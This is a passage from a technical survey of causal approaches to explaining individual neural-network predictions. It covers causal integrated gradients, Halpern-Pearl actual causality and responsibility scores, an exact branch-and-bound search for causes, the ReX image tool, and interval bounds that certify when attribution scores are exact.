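where the parents are the feature's direct causes, cᵢ predicts the feature from them, and hᵢ is the remainder. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a causal graph without loops and fit a model of each feature from its parents.
2. Move along the straight line in small steps and compute the network's derivatives at each one.
3. Use the fitted models to divide each feature's movement into a part that its parents explain and a remainder.
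4. Credit the feature with the effect of the remainder, and credit each parent with the effect of the movement it explains.

Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score is then

Rᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and j runs over the features that xᵢ directly causes. The first term is the direct part and the second is the indirect part.

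In the two-unit network with x₂ = x₁/2, the output's derivatives along the line from the zero baseline to the input are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Ordinary integrated gradients therefore gives x₂ the whole output of 2. Causal integrated gradients gives 2 to x₁, which equals its total effect, and 0 to x₂, because all the change in x₂ comes from x₁.

Although x₂ has a score of zero, it does affect the output. Setting x₂ to 0 in the joined model, with x₁ still at 2, lowers the output from 2 to 0. Like the intrinsic contribution described earlier, the score measures what x₂ adds beyond what it inherits. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on features at the top of the graph and may undervalue those in between.

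The formula counts influence through only one causal link. If x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₃, and the network uses only x₃, the formula credits x₂ with all the influence it passes to x₃ and gives x₁ no credit. An extended version counts influence through two links, so x₁ also receives credit.

The method keeps most of the formal properties of integrated gradients, some of them under conditions:

| Property | When it holds |
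|---|---|
| Scores sum to f(x) − f(b) | Always, apart from numerical error |
| If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature has a non-zero score | For the direct part of the score |
| Equal functions have equal scores | Same graph and feature equations |
| Scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores | Same graph and feature equations |
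| Interchangeable features have equal scores | Same parents, children and equations, as well as equal values and equal roles in the network |
| Features that the network ignores score zero | Not in general |

The restriction to the direct part matters. With f = x₁ − 2x₂, the link x₂ = x₁/2, a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (2, 0), only x₁ has changed, and the output has risen by 2. The direct part of x₁'s score is 2 and the indirect part is −2, so its total score is 0. x₂ receives the full 2 even though it has not changed, because under the link it would have risen to 1.

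Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features. They measured how setting each feature to its baseline would change the expected output of a linear predictor, given the features that have no causes of their own. For those top-level features, causal integrated gradients ranked the features almost exactly by the size of this effect. Causal Shapley values came close but took much longer to compute, and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. The predictor had no gates, so the experiment tests how the method handles links between features more than how it handles a complicated network.

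They then simulated cells whose development is driven by transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. A network predicted each cell's stage of development from the activity of over 2,300 genes. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, causal integrated gradients scored about 98 at finding the main transcription factors, higher than every competing method. None of the competitors used the causal graph, so the graph alone could explain part of this lead. To check, the researchers looked separately at cells in six transitions between stages. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right transcription factors significantly higher in all six, although the graph was the same for every cell.

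The last experiment used blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The researchers built the graph from a database of known gene interactions and removed 399 of its 12,136 links to eliminate loops. Transcription factors that respond to interferon ranked higher under causal integrated gradients than under ordinary integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. The other two methods were much better at finding genes whose activity changed, which made up 94% to 100% of their top ten genes, compared with 34% to 52% for causal integrated gradients. Which ranking is better depends on whether a biologist is looking for the regulators or the genes that respond to them. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a network.

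### Extending LRP in the same way

LRP could treat the feature SCM as extra layers below the network's inputs. This is an inference from the sharing rules, not a method from these papers. If x₂ = x₁/2 + u₂, where u₂ is the part of x₂ that x₁ does not explain, then after the ordinary backward pass LRP would divide x₂'s relevance between x₁ and u₂ in proportion to their contributions to x₂.

At the input (2, 1), u₂ is 0. Rule 0 first assigns 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, and x₂ then passes its 2 to x₁. The final score of 2 equals the total effect of x₁, although rule 0 gave the wrong value for its direct effect. Both inputs now shrink together, so h₂ stays active until they reach zero.

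The relevance of x₁ does not always match its total effect. If x₂ is 1.5, then u₂ is 0.5 and the output is 3. The extended rule assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to u₂. Setting x₁ to 0 while keeping u₂ at 0.5 changes the input to (0, 0.5) and lowers the output to 0.5, so the total effect is 2.5. The two values differ because this change closes the gate of h₂, while the frozen-gate model keeps it open.

To be useful, such an extension would need the feature equations, not only the graph, because it has to recover u₂ for the input being explained. If the features interact or depend on one another nonlinearly, someone must also choose a sharing rule for those equations. The z⁺ rule would be a poor choice because, if salt raises blood pressure and a drug lowers it, the drug would receive no relevance. Images raise a more basic problem. Martin and Haufe point out that a causal graph requires each variable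 to keep the same meaning throughout the data, but a given pixel may show a cat in one photograph and grass in the next.

### The causal model as the ground truth

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explanation methods disagree because researchers have neglected the causal model of the system in question, which is the ground truth that could settle their disputes. He lists six kinds of question: two about the data and what generates it, two about how a model works inside, and two about why the model made a decision and why that decision would have differed for another input.

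Karimi offers two theorems. The first is that the true SCM is sufficient to answer all six questions, which follows quickly from his definition of an accurate answer as the one the true SCM gives. The second is that the true SCM is necessary, because any other model gets at least one question wrong. To prove this, he assumes that any two different SCMs under consideration disagree on at least one question, which is very close to the conclusion.

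The second theorem also concerns the six questions together, and answering just one may require much less. For example, finding the direct effect of x₁ in the two-unit network takes two runs and no knowledge of how x₁ and x₂ are related. Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to aim for, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but never have.

Karimi uses the network's SCM to answer questions about the network's internals and the world's SCM to answer questions about bias in the environment. Someone who asks how to reverse a loan rejection needs both SCMs, because the network makes the decision but the person can act only on the real features. Karimi doesn't choose between unconditional and causal Shapley values.

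The world's SCM is usually unknown, and Karimi admits that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another. For example, algorithms that infer causal graphs from data can produce the wrong graph when there are hidden common causes. He recommends approximate causal models for high-stakes decisions, and accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns and biases.

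In the two-unit example, observations can't distinguish x₂ = x₁/2 from the opposite link, x₁ = 2x₂. The choice changes nearly everything.

| Quantity | If x₁ causes x₂ | If x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of removing x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |
| Causal integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

Both columns use the same network, input and data. Each method's scores also have the same sum in both columns, so checking conservation cannot reveal that the graph is wrong.

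### Learned graphs and wrong graphs

Causal SHAP learns the graph from data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes a link when a statistical test finds the two variables independent, and then assigns directions to as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link, averaging over the graphs that remain possible. Ng and colleagues use this graph to compute causal Shapley values, multiply each feature's score by the estimated size of its total effect on the target, and rescale the scores to sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

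In one simulation used to test Causal SHAP, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on cancer. In a summary of the results, a standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. But Causal SHAP's multiplication step gives 0 to any feature without a path to the target in the learned graph, so coffee would receive 0 even if the predictor used nothing else. If the PC algorithm missed the link from smoking to cancer, smoking would also receive 0, and the rescaling would distribute its credit among the other features.

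Ng and colleagues did not test such errors, because the PC algorithm found the correct graph in both of their simulations. On two medical datasets with unknown graphs, Causal SHAP reached accuracy scores of 0.8594 and 0.6271 in an insertion test, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best competitors. These gaps are far smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs, so the results provide little evidence that the learned graphs helped.

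For the simulated cells, Michiels and colleagues deliberately removed, reversed or added links among the main transcription factors in their graphs, then measured how well causal integrated gradients still found those factors. The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

| Change to the graph | 25% of links | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
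| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed links did the most harm. Added links did little harm, probably because the two genes show no dependence in the data, so the fitted model gives the false link a weight near zero. A false link would do more harm between features correlated through a common cause, such as ice-cream sales and drownings, because the correlation would give it a larger weight.

A missing common cause is harder to repair. Its influence ends up in the remainder hᵢ, so the method counts it as part of the feature's direct effect. A further simulation used features with exactly two causes and left one of them out of the graph. The estimated indirect effects were then wrong by more than half for 69% of the features whose causes interacted and 81% of those whose causes added up.

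## When is a feature an actual cause of one prediction?

Even with the right causal graph, effect sizes do not settle which features caused an individual prediction. A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows why:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the unit-level effect of removing either one is zero. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The output is overdetermined, meaning either input alone would have been enough to produce it.

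LRP's rule 0 also gives both inputs a score of zero. The hidden unit is off, so the output's bias receives all the relevance. The inputs would get the same scores in a network that did not use them and always returned 1. The average effect of x₁ is not zero. If the four possible inputs are equally common, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 0.5, but all of that increase comes from cases where x₂ is 0, unlike this one.

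### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced its central condition with a simpler one. Take an SCM M with background factors u. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

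- **AC1:** X = x and φ both occur.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that φ fails when X takes the values x′ and W stays at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are the contingency. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test from law, which X passes if φ would not have occurred without X.

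In the example, let φ be the outcome y = 1. Changing x₁ alone does not satisfy AC2 under any contingency, because the output stays at 1 whether or not x₂ and the hidden unit are held at their actual values. The same is true of x₂. Changing both inputs gives y = 0, so the pair is an actual cause, and Halpern calls each input part of a cause.

The earlier versions also let a contingency set variables to values they did not actually have. With x₂ set to 0, the output depends on x₁, so those versions count each input as a cause by itself. In Halpern's example, a forest burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough. An argument for the modified version is that it distinguishes this fire from one that needs both the lightning and the match, where it counts each as a cause by itself. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition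 of causation is right, and defends his by showing how it handles examples.

### Contingencies and hidden units

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit alone passes the but-for test for a cause.

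A small network can make the bank's decisions. Let m be 1 for a man and c be 1 for good credit.

- f = ReLU(m − c), which is 1 if the applicant fails a credit check
- y = ReLU(m − f), which is 1 if the bank grants the loan

For Alice, all four variables are 0. Setting m to 1 while holding f at 0 gives y = 1, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection, with f as the contingency. Setting c to 1 leaves y at 0 under every contingency, so her credit is not a cause. This matches the intuition that a credit score nobody looked at played no part in the rejection.

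The verdict depends on having f as a variable. The network ReLU(m + c − 1) makes the same decisions with a single unit, and there the only actual cause of Alice's rejection is the pair of gender and credit. The overdetermined example is just as sensitive. For binary inputs, the network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

also returns 1 if at least one input is 1. At (1, 1), only the third unit is on. Setting x₁ to 0 switches the third unit off and the second one on, which keeps the output at 1. But if the second unit stays at its actual value of 0, the output falls to 0, so x₁ is now an actual cause by itself.

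Halpern constructs the same situation with the forest fire and defends the result, arguing that someone who includes variables for the mechanism cares which mechanism produced the outcome. On this view, the causes of a neural network's prediction depend on how the network computes it and on which hidden units the analyst counts as variables.

Contingencies can also describe states that no input would produce, such as m = 1, c = 0 and f = 0 in the bank's network. This leads to a strange result in an example from Halpern, where a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison stays fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all versions of the definition. Halpern proposes considering how normal each contingency is, which requires a judgement that the SCM does not supply.

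Rule 0 uses a similar contingency, since it holds every gate at its actual value. Its scores can therefore identify some actual causes. Suppose the model includes the gates as variables and φ is the outcome that y is at least some threshold. If a feature's rule-0 score is greater than y minus the threshold, removing the feature with the gates fixed takes the output below the threshold. The feature then meets AC2 and is an actual cause. A low score doesn't rule out the feature as a cause, because other contingencies, or joint changes with other features, may reverse the outcome.

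### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns the all-or-nothing definition into a score. A's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on A. If A is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

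They used the 2001 definition. For the modified one, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give the formula

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

for the smallest total size of a cause X and its contingency W. A single feature takes its value from the smallest such total among the causes that include it. In the overdetermined example, the cause contains two inputs and the contingency is empty, so each input has a responsibility of 1/2. In the version with three hidden units, x₁ is a cause by itself but needs a contingency of one unit, which again gives 1/2. The score is the same although the list of causes has changed.

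Strobel and colleagues compute responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest contingency. By that formula, the overdetermined pair has a responsibility of 1. This makes sense for the pair as a whole but would be wrong for each member individually.

People's judgements offer some support for the original measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to individuals better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each person's count was from the right number.

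### Responsibility and relevance compared

The table compares two networks at the input (1, 1). Both return 1 there, but the first needs both inputs and the second needs only one.

| Score of each input | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting it to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility for y = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

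At this input, the Shapley values are the same for both networks. Rule 0 produces different scores for the two networks, but it gives the inputs no credit in the second. Responsibility also differs between the networks and gives credit in both.

Rule 0 can miss causes even when nothing is overdetermined. Let s be the number of votes for a candidate among eleven voters. The network

y = 1 − 2 · ReLU(5.5 − s) + 2 · ReLU(5 − s)

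returns 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. After a 6–5 win, both hidden units are off, so rule 0 gives every voter zero, although any of the six supporters could have reversed the result.

Unlike a relevance score, responsibility has no sign and does not measure the size of a change. It also doesn't satisfy conservation, since the voters' responsibilities sum to 6 after the 6–5 win and to 11/6 after the 11–0 win.

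Calling a feature an actual cause also requires specifying the outcome φ exactly. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 2 to 0. Suppose that only the inputs count as variables and that 0 is their only alternative value. If φ is "y is at least 1.5", each input is a cause with a responsibility of 1. If φ is "y is at least 0.5", x₂ is the only cause and x₁ has a responsibility of 0. Rule 0 gives the same scores in both cases because it explains the value of y, not whether y reaches a threshold.

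### Computing every cause of a prediction

Finding actual causes requires searching through sets of features and contingencies. Strobel and colleagues have an algorithm that finds all actual causes in models that combine an SCM over Boolean features with a trained network that takes those features as input. The outcome φ is that the network's output lies in a chosen range. Hidden units are not variables in these models, so contingencies can only hold features fixed.

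For each test, every feature has one of three roles:

- A cause takes the opposite of its actual value.
- A contingency feature keeps its actual value.
- A natural feature follows its equation and may respond to the change.

Testing every combination of roles would take up to 3ⁿ runs for n features.

The running example is a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The bank classifies anyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5 as high risk. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two".

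- income = U₁
- expenses = income ⊕ U₃
- cashflow = (expenses and not income) ⊕ U₂
- guarantor = U₅
- exposure = (cashflow and not guarantor) ⊕ U₄

Each of the five features is 1 if its condition holds: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, a guarantor, or unsecured exposure. For one applicant, only the first three hold, and the model predicts a risk of 0.66.

| Feature changed | What can respond | Result |
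|---|---|---|
| Expenses | nothing changes | Risk falls to 0.41 |
| Cashflow | exposure becomes 1 | Risk stays high unless exposure stays at 0 |
| Income | expenses, cashflow, exposure | Risk stays high under every contingency |
| Exposure | nothing | Risk stays high |
| Guarantor | exposure becomes 1 | Risk stays high under every contingency |

The applicant's high expenses are therefore a cause with an empty contingency and a responsibility of 1. Negative cashflow is a second cause, with exposure as its contingency and a responsibility of 1/2. For this applicant, the background factor U₄ reverses the usual rule, so removing the negative cashflow creates unsecured exposure, which masks the benefit. No larger set is a minimal cause.

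The feature SCM can change which features count as causes, as a second applicant shows. This person has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. The lack of high income is a cause by itself, because changing it also changes expenses and cashflow. The other minimal cause is the pair of expenses and exposure, with cashflow as the contingency. If the features could not affect one another, no single feature would be a cause, and the minimal causes would be the three possible pairs among income, expenses and exposure.

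### Branch and bound

The algorithm avoids most of the 3ⁿ tests by checking many contingencies at once:

1. Take candidate sets in order of size, and skip any that contain a cause already on the list.
2. Give the candidate features their opposite values and mark all others as undecided between natural and contingency.
3. Compute an interval for each undecided feature that covers its possible values under both roles, and pass the intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on its output.
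4. If every output within the bounds keeps the outcome, discard this group of contingencies. If none does, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, pick an undecided feature, make one group where it is natural and one where it is a contingency, and return to step 3 for each.

Strobel and colleagues pass intervals through the feature equations by replacing each logical operation with a polynomial that agrees with it at 0 and 1. For example, ab replaces "a and b", and a + b − 2ab replaces a ⊕ b.

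The guarantor in the first loan case shows why step 4 may need to split. When the guarantor is changed, exposure is 1 if it takes its natural value and 0 if it is held fixed, and the bounds on the risk are 0.35 and 0.83. This range includes 0.5, so the algorithm tests the two values of exposure separately and finds a high risk both times. The first bounds were too wide because interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same feature. For instance, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, although the difference is always 0.

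Wide bounds slow the algorithm down but do not produce wrong answers, since it keeps splitting until the bounds are conclusive. Strobel and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, the algorithm returns every minimal cause and no others, each with a smallest contingency. This guarantee applies to each individual prediction, but only relative to the given SCM and the chosen outcome.

### How far the exact search goes

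Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on random causal graphs, training a network on each, and stopped any run that reached 180 seconds. The outcome to be explained was that the prediction stayed within 0.3 of its actual value. The table gives median times in seconds.

| Features | Branch and bound | Exhaustive search | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 | over 180 |
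| 28 | 34.5 | over 180 | over 180 |

Branch and bound finished every run with up to 28 features, and 28 features allow about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of roles. At 30 features, a third of the runs took too long. In every case that exhaustive search also completed, the two methods found the same causes. With 10 features, the median time stayed near 4 seconds as the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden units.

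Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A run had no cause when no combination of feature values would move the prediction by more than 0.3. Because most runs had multiple causes, and nearly 30% had at least 15, reporting a single cause would usually omit other correct answers.

Many of the causes may also be too large to help a person understand a decision. Only 0.5% of the 10,885 minimal causes were single features, and about 40% contained more than eight. Limiting the search to causes with at most eight features extends it to larger graphs, and almost all runs with up to 38 features then finished in time.

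Continuous features would also require deciding which alternative values to allow, and the algorithm could no longer list all the possibilities. An image classifier has thousands of input pixels, far too many for the algorithm to handle.

### The food-assistance case study

The case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. Strobel and colleagues trained a network to predict whether reviewers would find an error in a household's case. They based the feature SCM on the federal eligibility rules. It has ten basic features and ten that follow from them, such as whether the household passes the asset test. The network flagged households with 11 distinct profiles in the test data, and branch and bound found all the causes for each profile in a median of 4.6 seconds.

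With the SCM, the median profile had 23 minimal causes. When Strobel and colleagues removed the links and treated the 20 features as independent, the median rose to 50. Over all profiles, they found 1,118 causes this way and classed 167 of them (14.9%) as spurious under their SCM.

Here, "spurious" means only that the household remained flagged when Strobel and colleagues made a set's changes and let the derived features respond. Such a set can still meet AC2, because AC2 allows a contingency that holds all the other features at their actual values. This recreates the test without links, so any set that changes the prediction in that test also meets AC2 in the feature SCM. The set might not be minimal, but it can't be ruled out under the definition for having no effect.

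In the loan example, removing the first applicant's negative cashflow does not lower the risk enough if exposure responds, so the case study's test would classify the cashflow as a spurious cause. Yet Strobel and colleagues correctly list it as an actual cause, with exposure as the contingency. The 14.9% therefore measures how often a change that works on the network alone would fail once other features responded, which matters to someone deciding what to change in the world.

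The figure comes from a simplified version of the rules and a weak predictor, which was 62.8% accurate, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer. A cause can also include a derived feature such as eligibility, which a caseworker cannot change directly.

### Sampling contingencies

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exact search with sampling. They repeatedly draw a set of candidate causes, a contingency and alternative values at random, then test whether the outcome persists if the candidates keep their values and whether it changes if the candidates take the alternatives. Their score, probabilistic causal impact, averages the results, so it measures how widely the outcome depends on a feature across contingencies rather than whether any suitable contingency exists.

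Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this score is positive exactly when the feature is an actual cause. The score matched actual causality in all ten checks on a synthetic model. It is higher for Alice's gender than for her credit, but the order reverses when contingencies are left out.

Sampling also works for continuous and random variables, but it can miss a cause that depends on a rare contingency. In the worst case, finding such a cause takes as much work as an exhaustive search. The method needs a full probabilistic causal model, and the analyst chooses how to weight different contingencies.

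### Responsibility maps for images

Chockler and colleagues built ReX, a tool that approximates responsibility for the parts of an image. It treats the classifier as a black box. Its causal model has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value replaces it. The model has one output, which is 1 if the classifier still gives the original class.

They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the original class when all other pixels are masked. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. Such an explanation is formally an actual cause, but it applies to the fully masked image, where revealing those pixels would restore the class.

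Sufficient responsibility can reverse the scores given by ordinary responsibility. In the overdetermined network, revealing either input is enough, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1, compared with an ordinary responsibility of 1/2. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both inputs must be revealed, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2, compared with an ordinary responsibility of 1.

Computing responsibility exactly is intractable for real images, so ReX approximates it in stages. It divides the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with different combinations of them masked. For each rectangle, it looks for the smallest set of other rectangles that can be masked without changing the class, but where masking this rectangle as well does change it. If that set contains k rectangles, this rectangle's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). ReX then divides the promising rectangles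 further, repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a responsibility map. Finally, it reveals pixels in descending order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class.

The formula in the ranking stage is closer to Chockler and Halpern's original measure than to sufficient responsibility. For single inputs, it gives 1/2 in the overdetermined network and 1 in the other. The map can therefore rank pixels differently from the definition it is meant to approximate, although the last stage checks that the chosen pixels are sufficient.

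Chockler and colleagues assume that pixels do not cause one another, since covering some of them leaves the others unchanged. Their definition therefore does not need contingencies. The assumption also makes causes easier to verify, since checking a single pixel takes only one run of the classifier.

As a result, the map describes only how the classifier responds to masking, not how the photographed objects affect one another. Chockler and colleagues warn that the assumption may be inaccurate for models that work with concepts. ReX also treats the classifier as a black box, so its variables don't include hidden units. It therefore could not identify Alice's gender as the cause of her rejection, because doing so requires holding the credit check fixed.

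Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods on four sets of photographs. They used each method's ranking to reveal pixels until the class returned, and also measured insertion and deletion curves, relative to the classifier's confidence in the full image. These are the results for the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Share of image needed | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is usually better) |
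|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer, LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the image, and GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values. On the other three sets, LRP needed 24% to 39% of the image, while ReX needed 3% to 4%.

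This is weak evidence against LRP in general. Chockler and colleagues ran each tool with its default settings, but Gibaru and Nyiri showed experimentally how much LRP's performance depends on the rule. The LRP software did not run on the other two classifiers. The first measure also favours ReX, which looks for small sufficient sets, whereas LRP divides an output. On a vision transformer, ReX still needed the smallest share of the image, but LIME had better insertion scores on all four sets.

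ReX did much worse than GradientSHAP and integrated gradients on deletion. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure of quality because an image may contain several sufficient sets of pixels. One photograph of a starfish has four, and the predicted class can stay the same until all four are damaged. This overdetermination explains why deletion scores are high for some images, but not the gap between methods, since all of them ranked pixels in the same photographs.

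Deletion is the more relevant test for finding what caused the class of the original image. Here, an actual cause is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class. If several sets of pixels are each sufficient for the class, the cause has to include pixels from every one of them. Insertion tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are sufficient by themselves, and ReX defines an explanation in terms of this kind of sufficiency.

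## What can an attribution guarantee about one prediction?

A suitable propagation rule is enough to make the scores sum to the output. Claims about how the network would respond to a changed input require calculations or further runs of the network, and claims about the world also require a correct causal model of the features.

### Conservation

Under a conserving rule, the scores and bias terms sum to the output by construction, so checking the sum tests only the software.

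Sarpong and Commey argue from such sums that if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. This follows only if unchanged features score zero. In an earlier example, causal integrated gradients gave the only changed feature a total score of 0 and gave all the credit to an unchanged feature, although the scores had the right sum.

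### The range in which a score is exact

While no gate switches, a ReLU network computes Σ Wᵢxᵢ + B, and the rule-0 score of feature i is Rᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ. Setting xᵢ to a therefore changes the output by exactly

(a − xᵢ)Wᵢ = (a/xᵢ − 1)Rᵢ,

where the second form requires xᵢ ≠ 0. The weights also determine where this stops being true. Let zₖ be the sum at unit k, and let sₖ be the derivative of that sum with respect to xᵢ. As xᵢ moves to a, the sum becomes zₖ + (a − xᵢ)sₖ, which reaches zero at

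a = xᵢ − zₖ/sₖ.

The exact range extends from xᵢ in each direction to the nearest value at which any unit switches. The calculated values for these nearest switches are correct, but those for more distant switches may be wrong because an earlier switch changes the derivatives. A single forward pass that computes derivatives along with the activations gives sₖ for every unit.

For the two-unit network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), the results are:

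| Feature changed | Gate of h₁ switches at | Gate of h₂ switches at | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, with x₂ = 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 and above |
| x₂, with x₁ = 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 to 2 |

The rule-0 score of x₁ is 0, so it predicts that do(x₁ = a) leaves the output at 2. This prediction is correct for every a from 1 to 2. Just below 1, the output is a + 1, and at a = 0 the prediction is wrong by 1. The score of x₂ is 2, and its exact range includes 0, so the score equals the effect of removing x₂.

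Gibaru and Nyiri give an example of an input exactly on a switching point, where the derivative for one feature is −1 or 0, depending on whether the software treats a unit with a sum of zero as off or on. The value −1 is correct for lowering the feature, and 0 is correct for raising it.

In a network with max-pooling, each window must also keep selecting the same input. Ties between units that stay at zero do not matter, because selecting any of them gives the same value.

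In large networks, the range over which an attribution is exact can be tiny when many features change together. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 switched gates in VGG-16, although the network's output hardly changed.

### Certifying the range with interval bounds

Interval bounds can show that no gate switches when several features change at once. Strobel and colleagues use them to bound a network's output, and the same calculation also bounds every hidden sum. The lower bound of a sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite values. A ReLU turns the interval [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)].

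If no interval for a hidden sum extends to both sides of zero, rule 0 is exact throughout the chosen range:

| x₁ | x₂ | Bounds on x₁ + x₂ | Bounds on x₁ − x₂ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | no |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | yes |

Interval bounds can fail to certify a range in which no gate switches. Suppose the network passes y through another ReLU. For x₁ from 1 to 4 and x₂ = 1, h₁ lies between 2 and 5 and h₂ between 0 and 3. The bounds on h₁ − h₂ are −1 and 5, although it is always 2. Splitting the range at x₁ = 2.5 gives bounds of 0.5 and 3.5 in each half, which certifies the whole range.

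Bounds are useful even when a gate switches. When x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and x₂ = 1, they place y between 0 and 3. The true range of y is 1 to 2, but the wider bounds still guarantee, without using relevance scores, that y is never negative.

### One replacement or every combination

A single additional forward pass gives the exact effect of one stated replacement on the network's output. Running the two-unit network at (0, 1) shows that do(x₁ = 0) lowers the output from 2 to 1, regardless of whether any gates switch. This result applies only to that replacement value; setting x₁ to 1, for example, has no effect on the output.

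Finding the effect of replacing every subset of n features can take 2ⁿ runs. In the example, the output is 2 with both features, 1 without x₁, 0 without x₂ and 0 without either.

A certified range can make the enumeration unnecessary. The range in the last row of the table above contains every combination of the actual values (2, 1) and the replacement values (1, 0). The network computes 2x₂ throughout this range, so replacing x₁ has no effect, and replacing x₂ lowers the output by 2, whether or not x₁ is also replaced. With n features, one such range gives the effects of replacing all 2ⁿ sets, because the effects of replacing individual features add. If some gates can switch, branch and bound can still resolve many combinations at once, as it did for certified actual causes, but the worst case remains exponential.

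### Claims about the world

Even an exact calculation about the world can be wrong if its feature SCM is wrong, and Strobel and colleagues assume that the SCM is faithful. As shown earlier, reversing the link between x₁ and x₂ changes the total effect of removing x₁ from 2 to 1.

A claim about one person also requires information about that person's background factors. Even if the claim is correct, it applies only to the prediction. Extending it to the actual outcome requires evidence that the outcome responds in the same way as the prediction, which it did not in the beach example.

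### The impossibility theorems

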